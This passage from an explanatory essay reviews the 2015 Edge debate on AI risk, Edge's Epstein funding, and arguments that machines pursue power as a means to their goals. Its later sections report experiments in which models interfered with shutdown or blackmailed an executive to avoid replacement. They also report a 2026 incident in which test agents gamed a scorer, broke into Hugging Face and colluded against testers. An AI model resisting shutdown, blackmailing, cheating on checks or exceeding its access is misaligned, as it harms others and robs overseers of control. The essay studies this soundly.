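| Danger rejected | 9 | Brooks, Scott Draves, Neil Gershenfeld, Dirk Helbing, Bart Kosko, Tomaso Poggio, Sheizaf Rafaeli, Roger Schank, Alexander Wissner-Gross |
| Another danger first | 7 | Ross Anderson, Joscha Bach, Jon Kleinberg with Sendhil Mullainathan, Kai Krause, Norvig, Alex Pentland, Bruce Schneier |
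| No position | 9 | Brian Christian, David Gelernter, Demis Hassabis with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, Marti Hearst, Seth Lloyd, Ursula Martin, Tim O'Reilly, Terrence Sejnowski, Murray Shanahan |
| Total | 32 | |

Several of these placements are doubtful. Dietterich, a machine learning specialist, could be counted as a sceptic, because he thinks that nobody will set off an intelligence explosion by accident and that engineers can easily limit what a new system may use. He is listed under "serious danger" because he also says that we can't rule out an explosion, and he therefore wants those limits in place.

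Schneier, a security expert, could instead be listed under loss of control. His main worry is that machines will break the law and that courts have no sensible way to punish them. But his complete essay also imagines an armed drone that drops its allegiance to the country that built it, which is loss of control in the ordinary sense. The table lists him under another danger because most of the essay is about the failure of the legal system, and he doesn't mention extinction.

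Helbing, who models societies with computers, accepts that we may not be able to control intelligent machines in the long run. This prospect alarms Yudkowsky, but Helbing is optimistic. He would rather let the machines develop their own ethics than impose ours, because he expects theirs to be better. Wissner-Gross, a scientist and inventor, expects intelligent machines to avoid destructive acts, but would still design them for safety.

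The DeepMind founders called safety and ethics a very serious subject, but in the same essay they complained about doomsday images in the media and said that reality was less extreme. The essay could be a polite rejection of fears about AI or a polite warning. "No position" is the safest label for it, though an unsatisfying one for three people who were trying to build AI.

Bach, a cognitive scientist, expects machines to outperform people at everything and to have the motives of whichever organisations use them. Whether that is dangerous depends on the organisations. Gershenfeld thinks extreme fears will fade as growth slows, but he also calls it prudent to ask whether AI is dangerous.

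Moving the essays by Schneier, Helbing, Wissner-Gross and the DeepMind founders to "serious danger" would give that class 11 essays. Moving only Dietterich's out would leave it with six. The class's share is therefore between a fifth and a third, and no reasonable sorting makes it a majority.

Relying on the passages that MIRI printed causes more error than the doubtful cases do. In Norvig's passage, for example, he disputes the intelligence explosion and describes computers as tools, so a reader who saw only that would put him among those who reject the danger. In the complete essay, he names unemployment and inequality as his most serious concern about future AI. The table sorts 26 authors by MIRI's passages, and a few of them would probably move in the same way if their complete essays were used.

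The four contributors with ties to MIRI are all among the seven listed under "serious danger". Of the other 28 essays, only those by Bongard, Dietterich and Hillis treat loss of control as something to prepare for. The ties don't discredit the four, since people who already held this view had a reason to join or advise the institute. More of the essays by computer professionals without such ties dismissed the danger than took it up.

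People with the same expertise also disagreed. Russell and Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook together, but Russell asked for research on giving machines the right objectives, while Norvig thought that AI does not fundamentally change an old difficulty in designing complex systems. Bongard and Brooks, who both build robots, are also in different rows of the table. Among the physicists, Freeman Dyson thought the question irrelevant, while Anthony Aguirre doubted that general AI was near but was deeply pessimistic about what would happen if it came.

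### What the spread can tell us

For comparison, in 2012 and 2013 the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom polled the participants in two conferences, the members of Greece's AI association and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they wrote to, 170 replied. Respondents were asked to suppose that machines would one day match people across most professions, and to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes for humanity. On average they gave 18 per cent to the worst, described in the questionnaire as an existential catastrophe, and 13 per cent to an outcome that was bad on balance. The 29 respondents from the most-cited group gave the worst outcome 8 per cent.

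The poll result is consistent with the table, even though more essays reject the danger than take it seriously. Somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at 8 per cent could honestly have written an essay in any of the four classes. One such person might call for urgent research, because 8 per cent is enormous when everyone's life is at stake. Another might argue that newspapers are far too gloomy about something that will probably go well, and a third might write about privacy. The poll measured how likely people thought a disaster was, whereas the essayists chose what to discuss in 700 words and were not asked for a number.

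The poll is also biased. Fewer than a third of those invited replied, Bostrom had a stake in the result, and the participants in one of the conferences, who gave the worst outcome a 24 per cent chance, had come specifically to discuss general AI. But Müller and Bostrom defined their groups before polling them, so a reader can see who declined to answer, whereas Brockman published no list of the people who turned him down.

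He also drew on his clients as a literary agent. BuzzFeed News describes the people he asked each year as a mixture of these authors and other prominent figures in science and technology. Gopnik disclosed in her column that he was her agent, and according to Scientific American he was also Pinker's. The journalist Virginia Heffernan (2026) writes in *The billionaires' eugenics project* that he was her agent for her technology writing. An agent's clients tend to be people who write popular books, and such people often have a large, quotable thesis. It is not obvious whether this favoured alarm about AI or the debunking of that alarm, since there is a market for both.

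So the proportions in the collection don't show how opinion divided among scientists, or even among computer scientists. The collection is a much better guide to which arguments were in circulation. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was then deciding whether to fund work on AI risk, used Edge in this way. MIRI reports that Open Philanthropy called the arguments in "The Myth of AI" "broadly representative" of those it had encountered against taking the risk seriously. That claim is about the range of objections, which 18 people can cover reasonably well even if they aren't typical.

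### Who paid for Edge

Edge's finances became news in 2019, after the financier Jeffrey Epstein was arrested on sex-trafficking charges. BuzzFeed News examined the 2001–2017 tax filings of the Edge Foundation, the non-profit behind the website. Foundations linked to Epstein had given $638,000 of the almost $857,000 that Edge received in donations, about three-quarters. The filings confirmed a figure that Evgeny Morozov, a technology critic and former client of Brockman's, had already reported.

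Edge received less from donations than from book contracts, which the filings show brought in about $1.48 million, beginning in 2005. Epstein gave a little over a quarter of the combined total. BuzzFeed News calculated that the book income would have covered Edge's basic running costs, about $1.27 million including the website, but not the additional $706,000 it spent on travel, conferences and meetings. On these figures, Epstein mainly paid for the events. The best known was an annual "billionaires' dinner", held around the TED conference, where scientists met the heads of technology companies. His money also funded a $100,000 prize, which Edge awarded to the physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch told BuzzFeed News that he had not recognised Epstein's name.

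Epstein's gifts to Edge overlapped with the AI debates. The filings show no gifts from 2006 to 2008, when the first criminal case against him was under way. In 2008 he was convicted of soliciting prostitution from a minor. He resumed giving in 2009, with at least $50,000 a year for three years. Fanpage.it's *Il virus Epstein* quotes a June 2009 email in which Brockman asked Epstein whether he would like to sponsor that year's event, so Edge sought his sponsorship at least once after the conviction. Epstein's last recorded gift was $30,000 in 2015, the year of the question about thinking machines. The last billionaires' dinner took place that March. The annual question continued for three more rounds without him, which is further reason to think it didn't depend on his money.

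Besides giving Edge money, Epstein took part in some of its annual questions and went to its dinners, according to The New Republic's *Jeffrey Epstein’s Intellectual Enabler*. His name is not on Edge's list for 2015, but because Edge removed his profile in 2019, the site's present pages are weaker evidence that he did not take part that year.

The US Department of Justice has since released emails that bear on who was invited. The 19th's *How Epstein’s influence shaped the exclusion of women in STEM* (2026) describes a 2018 exchange about a private gathering that Brockman was planning in Connecticut. Epstein objected to the two women on the guest list, calling them "weak, and a distraction". Brockman defended inviting them, writing that they had contributed to a related book on AI and that no publisher would now buy one with essays by 25 men and no women. He also wondered whether Epstein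 should stay away for the sake of appearances.

The exchange took place three years after the debate on thinking machines and concerned a meeting, not the annual question, so it can't explain why only one in six respondents in 2015 was a woman. It does show that Edge's largest donor wanted fewer women at its meetings and said so to the man who drew up the lists. Heffernan, who answered the 2015 question, says that Brockman kept her at a distance and that she never met the men at the dinners.

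None of this is evidence of what any contributor believed about AI. Many of them had no reason to know who the donors were. Within days of learning about the connection, the science writer Carl Zimmer asked Edge to delete his profile. A name in the released files can also mean very little. Heffernan's was there because Brockman had copied Epstein in on about a dozen of his mass emails.

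## Would an intelligent machine want power?

Several of the sceptics in the two Edge exchanges accepted that machines might one day outthink people but saw little to fear, arguing that an intelligent machine would have no wish to rule anybody. Their opponents mostly agreed with them about where goals come from but drew the opposite conclusion.

### Ambition as an inheritance from evolution

Steven Pinker argued that intelligence does not imply a desire for power, first in his reply to Lanier and then, in much the same words, in January. *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015) starts from the theory that a mind works by processing information. On this theory, believing something means storing information, thinking means computing with it, and wanting something means correcting one's course towards a target, as a control system does. If these are separate, a machine can have a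 lot of one and little of another, as a thermostat has a goal but almost no intelligence. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, which shaped our brains in a way that occasionally produces a despot. He concluded that people who expect a takeover are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence in general. He thought it telling that so few of them imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no urge to dominate.

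Other respondents also traced human ambition to evolution. The evolutionary biologist Pagel (2015), in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, wrote that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive, or more accurately to reproduce, and that computers don't mind being switched off. Bach (2015), in *The Age Of The New Machines*, called intelligence a toolbox and attributed our desire for power to primate evolution. He was less relaxed than Pinker about intelligent machines, because he expected them to take their motives, "at least initially", from the organisations that use them. He didn't explain what might happen after that.

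S. Abbas Raza, the founding editor of the website 3 Quarks Daily, took the evolutionary argument furthest by asking how anyone would build an intelligent machine. *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* (Raza, 2015) considers two routes. Engineers could write programs for separate tasks and join them together. They would also have to write the machine's values, and could easily stop it from changing the basic ones. Or they could copy the human brain, including its emotional centres. But our emotions fit our bodies and their needs, and a machine would need very different things to survive. To develop purposes of its own, it would have to go through reproduction, variation and natural selection, which takes far too long. Raza concluded that people end up choosing the values on both routes.

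AI companies have since taken a third route, training a large network on text and then adjusting it by rewarding the answers and actions that people or automatic checks approve of. Nobody writes the values in as a list. The process resembles natural selection in that behaviour that earns a reward becomes more common, whether or not the designers intended it. So a machine with no Darwinian history could still pick up aims that nobody chose, a possibility that Raza's choice between programming and evolution leaves out.

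Roger Schank, a veteran AI researcher, thought the worry was silly. If anyone could build a robot that walked and talked, he argued, its first use would be as a household servant, and nobody would give it the ability to talk to other servants and form a union. In *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, Schank (2015) wrote that human servants can be annoying because they are people with needs, and that computers have none. Bruce Schneier, who was worried about machines, made a similar assumption. He wrote that threatening to destroy a lawbreaking machine would have no effect on it unless somebody had deliberately programmed it to preserve itself.

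Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, also posted his reply to Lanier on his blog, The Technium, as *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*. He proposes that if an AI makes decisions we dislike, we will simply reprogram it. The frightening case is an AI that locks its makers out, but he can't see what it would gain by that. He says it might as easily decide to let anybody alter it, or to merge with human willpower. A few lines later, though, he observes that people can't easily rewrite their own basic mental code, that being able to do so seems to be an evolutionary disadvantage, and that AIs may need the same self-protection. This rather undercuts his argument, because if being hard to alter helped our ancestors, an AI might gain a similar advantage by locking its makers out.

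### Would clever machines be cooperative?

Two respondents went further and predicted that intelligence would make machines friendly. Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in *Engines Of Freedom* that much intelligent-seeming behaviour may come from a drive to keep as many futures open as possible. A robot that holds a tool, for example, can reach more futures than one that doesn't. He expected such a machine to understand people well, because it would need their collaboration, and to avoid destructive acts, because these are hard to undo and so reduce its options. He thought even a selfish machine would see a reason to be kind, because treating lesser intelligences well would raise the odds that it lives in a universe where greater ones do the same for it.

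A machine that maximises its future freedom of action is very nearly a machine that seeks power. Wissner-Gross called wealth "arguably just a measure of freedom" and the financial markets the ultimate honeypot for such systems. He therefore agreed with those who were worried about what the machine would pursue, but disagreed with them about how it would behave. His prediction that it would behave well holds only while people help the machine as partners more than they hinder it as obstacles. Getting rid of a rival is irreversible, but it can open up more options than it closes. He seems to have recognised this problem, since he recommended, for safety, that designers maximise humanity's freedom of action instead of the machine's.

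Dirk Helbing's hope that machines would evolve better ethics than ours rests on a similar prediction. In *Distributed Collective Intelligence*, Helbing (2015) argued that people pursue their own advantage, which results in crime, crises and war. He thought machines would probably learn that cooperation is beneficial and that diversity helps innovation.

Helbing may well be right that capable machines would discover cooperation, but they wouldn't necessarily cooperate with people. A machine can also learn that cooperation is useful without learning to value the people it cooperates with. Helbing mentions that people learned to ride horses. That partnership lasted until tractors and lorries did the work better, and then the number of working horses collapsed.

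### Goals that nobody has to build in

The main reply to all of these sceptics is the fourth step of Bostrom's argument, that a machine can have a reason to gain power without having an appetite for it. Omohundro gave Edge's readers a one-paragraph version, using the term "rational drives" for what Bostrom calls instrumental goals. He drew his list of drives from studies of approximately rational systems that repeatedly improve themselves, and it includes making copies of oneself as well as the usual staying switched on and gaining resources.

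Suppose the only job of Schank's servant is to have dinner ready at seven. If somebody switches it off at six, there will be no dinner. If the robot can foresee this, it has a reason to stay on, although nobody gave it a fear of death and it has no needs in Schank's sense. If ingredients cost money, it also has a reason to get money. Pinker, Pagel and Bach explained why people want to survive for its own sake. Their explanation may be correct, but it doesn't cover a machine that wants to survive only so that it can finish its job.

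Muehlhauser made the same reply to Pinker in the second of his three corrections for MIRI. He was glad that Pinker accepted the orthogonality thesis, and he agreed with Pinker that it would be anthropomorphic to expect a megalomaniac. But he argued that the best plan for an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would be to turn all available resources into computers and remove anything that might interrupt the calculation, including people, who can make nuclear bombs and rival AIs.

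Muehlhauser's third correction concerned Kelly, who had treated self-protection as one of many scenarios an AI might pick. Muehlhauser replied that nearly every goal favours it. If someone reprogrammed the pi machine to write poetry, the world would contain fewer digits of pi, and the machine could predict this. In a footnote he allowed one exception, that a machine would accept a change if it strongly trusted whoever was making it to do a better job than the machine could. He did not think a superhuman machine would ever trust us that much.

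A simple example gives some idea of how strong the claim about "nearly every goal" is. Suppose that a machine faces four possible outcomes and that its goal is a ranking of them, with every ranking equally likely. If people switch it off, it gets one fixed outcome. If it stays on, it can pick any of the other three. The switched-off outcome comes top in a quarter of the rankings, so staying on is the better choice for three-quarters of the possible goals. If staying on gives access to 99 outcomes, it is better for 99 per cent of them. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a class of idealised decision problems, most goals favour keeping options open.

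The best objection to the argument is that engineers don't choose goals at random. The count covers every possible ranking, including the absurd ones, while a company would try to choose a goal under which the machine accepts being switched off. The count shows that this takes deliberate work, but not that the work is hard. Another objection is that many goals have a natural stopping point. Somebody who wants one cup of tea doesn't need the world's tea supply. Bostrom's answer in *Superintelligence* is that a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has done so, and could go on using resources to check. That follows only if the machine would use any amount of resources to reduce a tiny doubt. It would stop if its goal also included saving resources.

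The argument also requires a certain kind of machine. Ordinary programs have calculated pi for decades without interfering with people, because they have no representation of people. In his answer on Edge, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby wrote that AIs in 2015 had at most trivial motivations, that these were not connected to a comprehensive picture of the world, and that the machines could take only a narrow range of actions, such as turning a furnace on and off. He thought that people were projecting "primate dominance dramas" onto AIs, but he also wrote that we could transform them. The things he found missing are roughly the conditions under which the instrumental argument begins to apply. An AI agent that can plan, browse the web and run code comes much closer to meeting those conditions than any system he could have cited in 2015.

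In MIRI's excerpt of his answer, Joshua Bongard says the danger would correlate with how much leeway we give a machine in fulfilling the goals we set. He expects a machine told to pull broken widgets off a conveyor belt to mostly destroy jobs, and one told to educate a displaced worker to create some. One told to "survive, reproduce, and improve" would teach us a lot about different ways of thinking, but probably for a very short time. Omohundro argued that a machine given either of the first two instructions may also pursue some of the goals in the third, and more so the more it understands and the more leeway it has.

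### Hume's gap and drifting organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky began from the same premise as Pinker. He took it from the philosopher David Hume, who noticed in 1739 that writers slip from describing how the world *is* to claiming how it *ought* to be without explaining the step. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) applies this to machines and argues that a machine's goals contain information that its beliefs don't. He compares two futures, one with a civilisation of diverse and mostly happy minds, and one in which most of the matter in the universe has become paperclips. If a machine prefers the first, some step in its workings ranks it above the second. We can imagine an equally intelligent machine with that step reversed, so intelligence alone doesn't determine which future a machine prefers.

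Pinker infers from the gap between intelligence and goals that a brilliant machine need not want to dominate anyone, and Yudkowsky infers that it need not want anything we would call good. Both inferences are valid and compatible, but they leave open what a machine would do in pursuit of a goal that is neither wicked nor quite what its makers intended. In Yudkowsky's illustration, engineers train an AI by showing it pictures of smiling people labelled as valuable. At first it makes people smile, and the method seems to work. Later, when it is much more capable, it covers the universe with microscopic smiling faces. Yudkowsky adds that he is not predicting superintelligence soon, but he worries that people might have to get its goals right the first time.

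Daniel Hillis, who had designed some of the fastest parallel computers of the 1980s, expected machines to be "hungry for power". He gave no mechanism, but *I Think, Therefore AI* (Hillis, 2015) compares them to governments and corporations, the ambitious, half-independent things that people have long been building. We designed these organisations to serve us, but imperfectly, and they developed goals of their own. He wrote that no intelligent chief executive believes the company efficiently serves its shareholders, and that we can no longer fully control these organisations but would starve without them. He expected thinking machines to be like that, "only more so", and did not say where between panacea and apocalypse we would end up.

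Pinker could reply that corporations consist of people, who bring their primate drives to work, so it is no surprise if corporations grab for power. That explains some of the drift, but much of it has duller causes. In 2016 American regulators fined Wells Fargo because its staff, trying to meet the bank's sales targets, had opened huge numbers of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. This could happen without anyone craving power, because the targets didn't take into account whether customers wanted the accounts, which is close to the problem Stuart Russell described to Edge.

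### Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"

Russell replied to Lanier after the other commentators and after Muehlhauser's corrections. Its title refers to a famous physicist's dismissal of atomic power as moonshine, made the day before another physicist thought of the chain reaction. Russell thought that concern about AI ending the world required only a convincing argument that the possibility is more than infinitesimal, not proof, and he did not claim that it will happen. He granted that many arguments for concern were unconvincing, particularly those that extrapolate computer speeds or have machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. He complained that many of the other contributors were answering these and ignoring the better ones from Omohundro and Bostrom.

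The better argument is about the ability to make high-quality decisions, not about consciousness. Russell measures the quality of an action by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The best decision is the action with the highest total. The values come from the utility function, which a human designer presumably writes. A decision can therefore be good by this definition even if the designer wrote the wrong function.

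Russell saw two problems with this arrangement. The function may not match human values, which are at best very hard to pin down. And any sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing and to acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". Either problem would be less serious alone. People could fix a wrong objective like an ordinary bug if the machine let them correct it, and they would have much less reason to interfere with a machine that protected itself while pursuing exactly what they wanted. But a capable machine with the wrong objective has a reason to prevent the correction.

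Russell used the mathematics of optimisation to explain why a slightly wrong objective could be so harmful. If the state of the world depends on *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, the system will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the solution. Russell compared this to the stories of King Midas, the genie in the lamp and the sorcerer's apprentice, in which people get exactly what they ask for. A machine with access to the internet, and through it to most of our infrastructure, could do such harm irreversibly. FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, reprinted the passage on its website as a description of its position.

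### A factory and a river

A numerical example makes the claim about extremes easier to judge. An AI controls how much water a factory draws from a river, an amount *w* that can be anything from 0 to 100. The factory produces 2*w* units of output and earns 10 for each, so its earnings are 20*w*. Drawing water also harms the river, and the loss to everyone who depends on it is worth 0.2 × *w*². The owners have told the AI to maximise earnings but haven't mentioned the river.

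| Water drawn (*w*) | Earnings (20*w*) | Loss to the river (0.2*w*²) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 500 | 125 | 375 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 75 | 1,500 | 1,125 | 375 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

The AI picks *w* = 100 and earns 2,000, the highest figure in its column. The true value of that choice is 0, the same as closing the factory. The best choice overall is *w* = 50, which is worth 500. At that point, one more unit of water would earn 20 and do about 20 of damage to the river. Each further unit does more damage than it earns, and the last one earns 20 while doing about 40 of damage. The AI does this without any hostility to the river. Its objective gives the river no value, so it would accept any amount of damage for one more unit of earnings.

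The table also shows why early success is poor evidence. If the factory starts with a weak pump that can't draw more than 30, the AI runs it at full power, and the true value is 600 − 180 = 420. A better pump, one that reaches 50, raises this to 500. In every test so far, a more powerful system has been better for everyone. The next upgrade makes things worse, even though the AI and its objective haven't changed. Yudkowsky's smiling faces example follows the same pattern, except that the AI's intelligence increases instead of the pump's power.

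The effect doesn't always appear, and Russell wrote only that it "often" does. The neglected variable must depend on something the system controls. If drawing water did not affect the river, the AI would have no reason to alter it. The harm must also be large enough. With a loss of 0.1 × *w*², drawing the full 100 would be the best choice, worth 1,000, and the careless objective would give the right answer. Earnings must also keep rising. If the factory could sell only 80 units of output, the AI would earn nothing extra by drawing more than 40, and if pumping cost anything it would stop there, for a true value of 480.

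The owners could also put the river into the objective, or forbid the AI to draw more than 50. Either would work perfectly here because we know what the river is worth. In real cases, the list of things people care about is very long, nobody has written it down, and people would disagree about what belongs on it.

For this reason Russell wanted to change the goal of AI research, which he said had always been to improve decisions whatever the objective. He wanted machines "provably aligned with human values" instead of pure intelligence, and he expected the field to treat this as part of the job, much as fusion researchers treat containment. He thought regulating basic research was neither feasible nor sensible. In his January essay, excerpted by MIRI, he pointed out that AI had copied economics and statistics in taking the objective as given from outside, so that a bad result counted as somebody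 else's fault. If he behaved like that, he wrote, people would blame him. He argued that we expect people to learn what is desirable, and that domestic robots and self-driving cars would need to learn it too, long before anyone built a superintelligence. "Provably" is a demanding standard, though, because a proof would need a formal statement of the values, and the difficulty of writing one was Russell's first problem.

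Pinker answered this argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay for a later collection that Brockman edited. He mentions an AI that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town, along with the usual paperclips and smiley faces. He calls these scenarios self-refuting because they assume people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also assume a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to make elementary mistakes of understanding.

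Half of Pinker's reply is about safeguards, and depends on whether people would test the AI properly. The other half is about motives, and there he seems to contradict himself. The factory's AI could know all about the river and the people downstream, including that they would prefer *w* = 50, and still pick 100. Expecting it to act on that knowledge means expecting the right goal to come with intelligence, and Pinker's original argument was that goals don't come with intelligence. His reply is more convincing as a prediction about how engineers will build AI. Today's chatbots learn to follow requests in ordinary language, and they rarely take anyone as literally as the genie does. But whether training really gives them the goal of doing what people mean is an empirical question.

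### What models do when someone is about to shut them down

In 2015 nobody could study this in a laboratory because, as Yudkowsky admitted, the algorithms were not clever enough to show the difficulties he expected. Ten years later they were, and several groups have tried to study it.

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned the model that the computer would shut down before it could finish. The researchers counted how often the model interfered with the shutdown to keep working. In an early batch, OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The full study covered 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. Some models hardly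 ever interfered, while others did so in up to 97 per cent of runs under some wordings, despite an explicit instruction not to.

This looks like Schank's servant refusing to be switched off before dinner, but the instructions conflicted. The model had to finish the problems and also allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test and read the models' written reasoning. They concluded that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. When they reworded the instructions to make clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths, the models stopped interfering with it.

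The result of the shutdown experiment counts against the idea that these models value their own survival. It is weaker evidence against Russell's argument, because he never claimed that they would. He argued that a system protects itself in order to complete its task, so it should stop protecting itself when the task, properly stated, includes shutting down. The more practical problem remains, because people often give ambiguous instructions, and some models resolved the ambiguity by staying on.

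Anthropic ran a harsher test, also in 2025, in which 16 models from several companies each played an email assistant at an invented firm, usually with a goal that the firm's management was about to abandon. The model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In control runs with neither the threat of replacement nor the conflict of goals, none of the models did.

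Critics objected that the scenario steers the model towards blackmail. It contains little besides a secret and a deadline, and a model trained on many thrillers is likely to continue the story in the usual way. Anthropic conceded that the crowded set-up may have made the option unusually conspicuous, and said it knew of no such case in real use. But in Anthropic's own runs, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55 per cent of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, against about 7 per cent when it wrote that it was probably in a test. One would expect the reverse if it had simply been playing along with an obvious fiction. Still, what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour, and newer models have since replaced those in both experiments.

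The experiments show that a model can treat its own replacement as an obstacle to overcome. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary work, because the researchers arranged everything that led up to it. The events of July 2026 were not arranged in this way, but they have other weaknesses as evidence.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, on a set of cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve. During the tests the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI then let in three outside investigators. Two were from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and one was from the safety group Redwood Research.

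Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a hack lasting several days that agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had put in separate closed-off environments, used the board. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, published under the same title a day later, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They spent the following days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheats.

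The agents seemed mostly to want to understand how the scorer worked, and the attack on another company was part of that research. The investigators concluded that stealing the answers was not the main motive for the break-in.

The agents apparently aimed for a good mark in a test, and they gained unauthorized access to another company's computers because it was useful for that. Nothing in this resembles an alpha male, but it is hard to think of a closer real case of what Omohundro and Russell described. The incident counts against Bach's expectation that a machine's motives would initially be those of its users, since OpenAI certainly didn't want this. It also counts against Pinker's expectation that a clever machine would avoid elementary misunderstandings. An agent that tries to trick a scorer into accepting a cheat presumably understands that the scorer is supposed to reject it, and that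 understanding didn't stop these agents from cheating.

Helbing was right that machines would learn to network and cooperate, but the agents cooperated with one another against the people testing them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some agents accepted failure on their own tasks for the benefit of the group, and described this as "sacrificing" themselves. One wrote, "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then went along with an experiment that would make it fail. So not all the agents protected themselves, although self-preservation is one of the drives on Omohundro's list. His argument can accommodate this, because it treats survival only as a means, and an agent that cares about the group's result has no reason to insist on its own survival. This does suggest that anyone who looks only for self-preservation could miss important behaviour.

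Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier this felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is a personal judgement about where things are heading, and the motive her own team identified was much narrower than takeover. The behaviour also may not generalise, because the tests were about hacking and the agents were meant to break into computers, though not into that target. The same behaviour from an agent doing somebody's accounts would be stronger evidence that capable systems seek resources whatever their task.

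The evidence about motives is also weaker than the evidence about what happened. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, to analyse it. Mother Jones reports that they noticed no case of the model lying to them but were not confident that they would have detected one. Much of what we know about the agents' reasons comes from what the agents wrote down, which may be incomplete.

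METR has since asked for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it asks, among other things, whether investigators can trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs that rewarded it. The answer also matters for the old dispute. The agents may have worked out from their task that access to Hugging Face would help, as the instrumental argument predicts. Or earlier training may have rewarded similar behaviour, in which case they had acquired a habit through something like the selection that Raza thought a machine would never undergo.

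## Was human-level AI near?

Many of the sceptics on Edge did not discuss what goals an intelligent machine would have, because they didn't expect anyone to build one for a very long time, if ever. If they were right, carelessly specified objectives and instrumental goals would not be a problem this century. A few thought that a computer could not think even in principle. Most accepted that it could, and argued about how far off it was or whether recent progress was leading to it.

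### Thinking, feeling and french fries

The flattest denial came from David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, who argued that computers will never think. In *Why Can't "Being" Be Computed?*, Gelernter (2015) said that no computer can produce french fries, because fries are physical and a computer produces only information. Happiness, he wrote, is likewise a physical state of a particular object, a person. He also thought that the mind is a spectrum, from concentrated reasoning at the top to dreaming at the bottom, where feeling takes over, and that something with only the top end has no mind.

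Even if all of this is true, it doesn't bear on human-level AI, which is about doing intellectual work. The product of such work is often information, so a computer that writes out a correct proof has produced a proof, even though one that simulates a fryer has cooked nothing. Gelernter accepts that computers can imitate important aspects of reasoning, and none of Bostrom's five steps needs a machine that feels anything. Gelernter also refuses to credit a computer with what the machines attached to it do, since "robots can fly but computers can't", but the same rule would deny a brain credit for what its body does.

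*I Could Be Wrong* (2015), Freeman Dyson's three-sentence reply, expressed doubt but gave no reason. His son, George Dyson, argued in *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name* (2015) that no single deterministic machine will think as people do, because creative thought requires the freedom to make mistakes and to drop logic from one moment to the next. He thought that networks of machines without that rigidity might manage it. Today's chatbots choose each word partly at random and make plenty of mistakes, so his argument doesn't seem to rule them out.

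### Centuries, or a completely open question

Rodney Brooks accepted that human-level AI was possible but disputed that it was near. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), published on Robohub three days before Lanier's talk went online, he told everyone to relax. He thought people had mistaken real progress in one part of AI for progress towards a being with intentions. Deep learning could label a photograph "cat" without understanding that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. His own Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, was perhaps the most purposeful robot on the market. It detects dirt rattling in its suction system and circles until the rattling stops, but it doesn't know that houses or people exist.

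He didn't expect faster computers to fix this. Winged aircraft had existed for more than a century before Russ Tedrake's group at MIT worked out the mathematics of stalling and got one to land on a perch, as birds do all the time. A dangerous AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools that could outmanoeuvre people, and enough insight into humans to outwit them, all of which Brooks considered much harder than landing on a perch. He thought this would take "most likely, centuries", and that thirty years might, with spectacular luck, produce an AI with the intentions of a lizard.

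Brooks then called the time scale "a completely open question". He cited an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, published by MIRI, of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. It found that experts had done no better than amateurs, and that both groups tended to expect human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Brooks concluded that everybody was guessing.

That conclusion undermines his own estimate too. If forecasters say "about twenty years" whatever the truth is, they would have said it in 1960 and would also say it twenty years before the real event. Their record shows that the forecasts carry almost no information, so the date remains as uncertain as before. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five cases, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's early attack on the field,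 and concluded that experts are generally overconfident, which applies also to experts who say human-level AI is centuries away.

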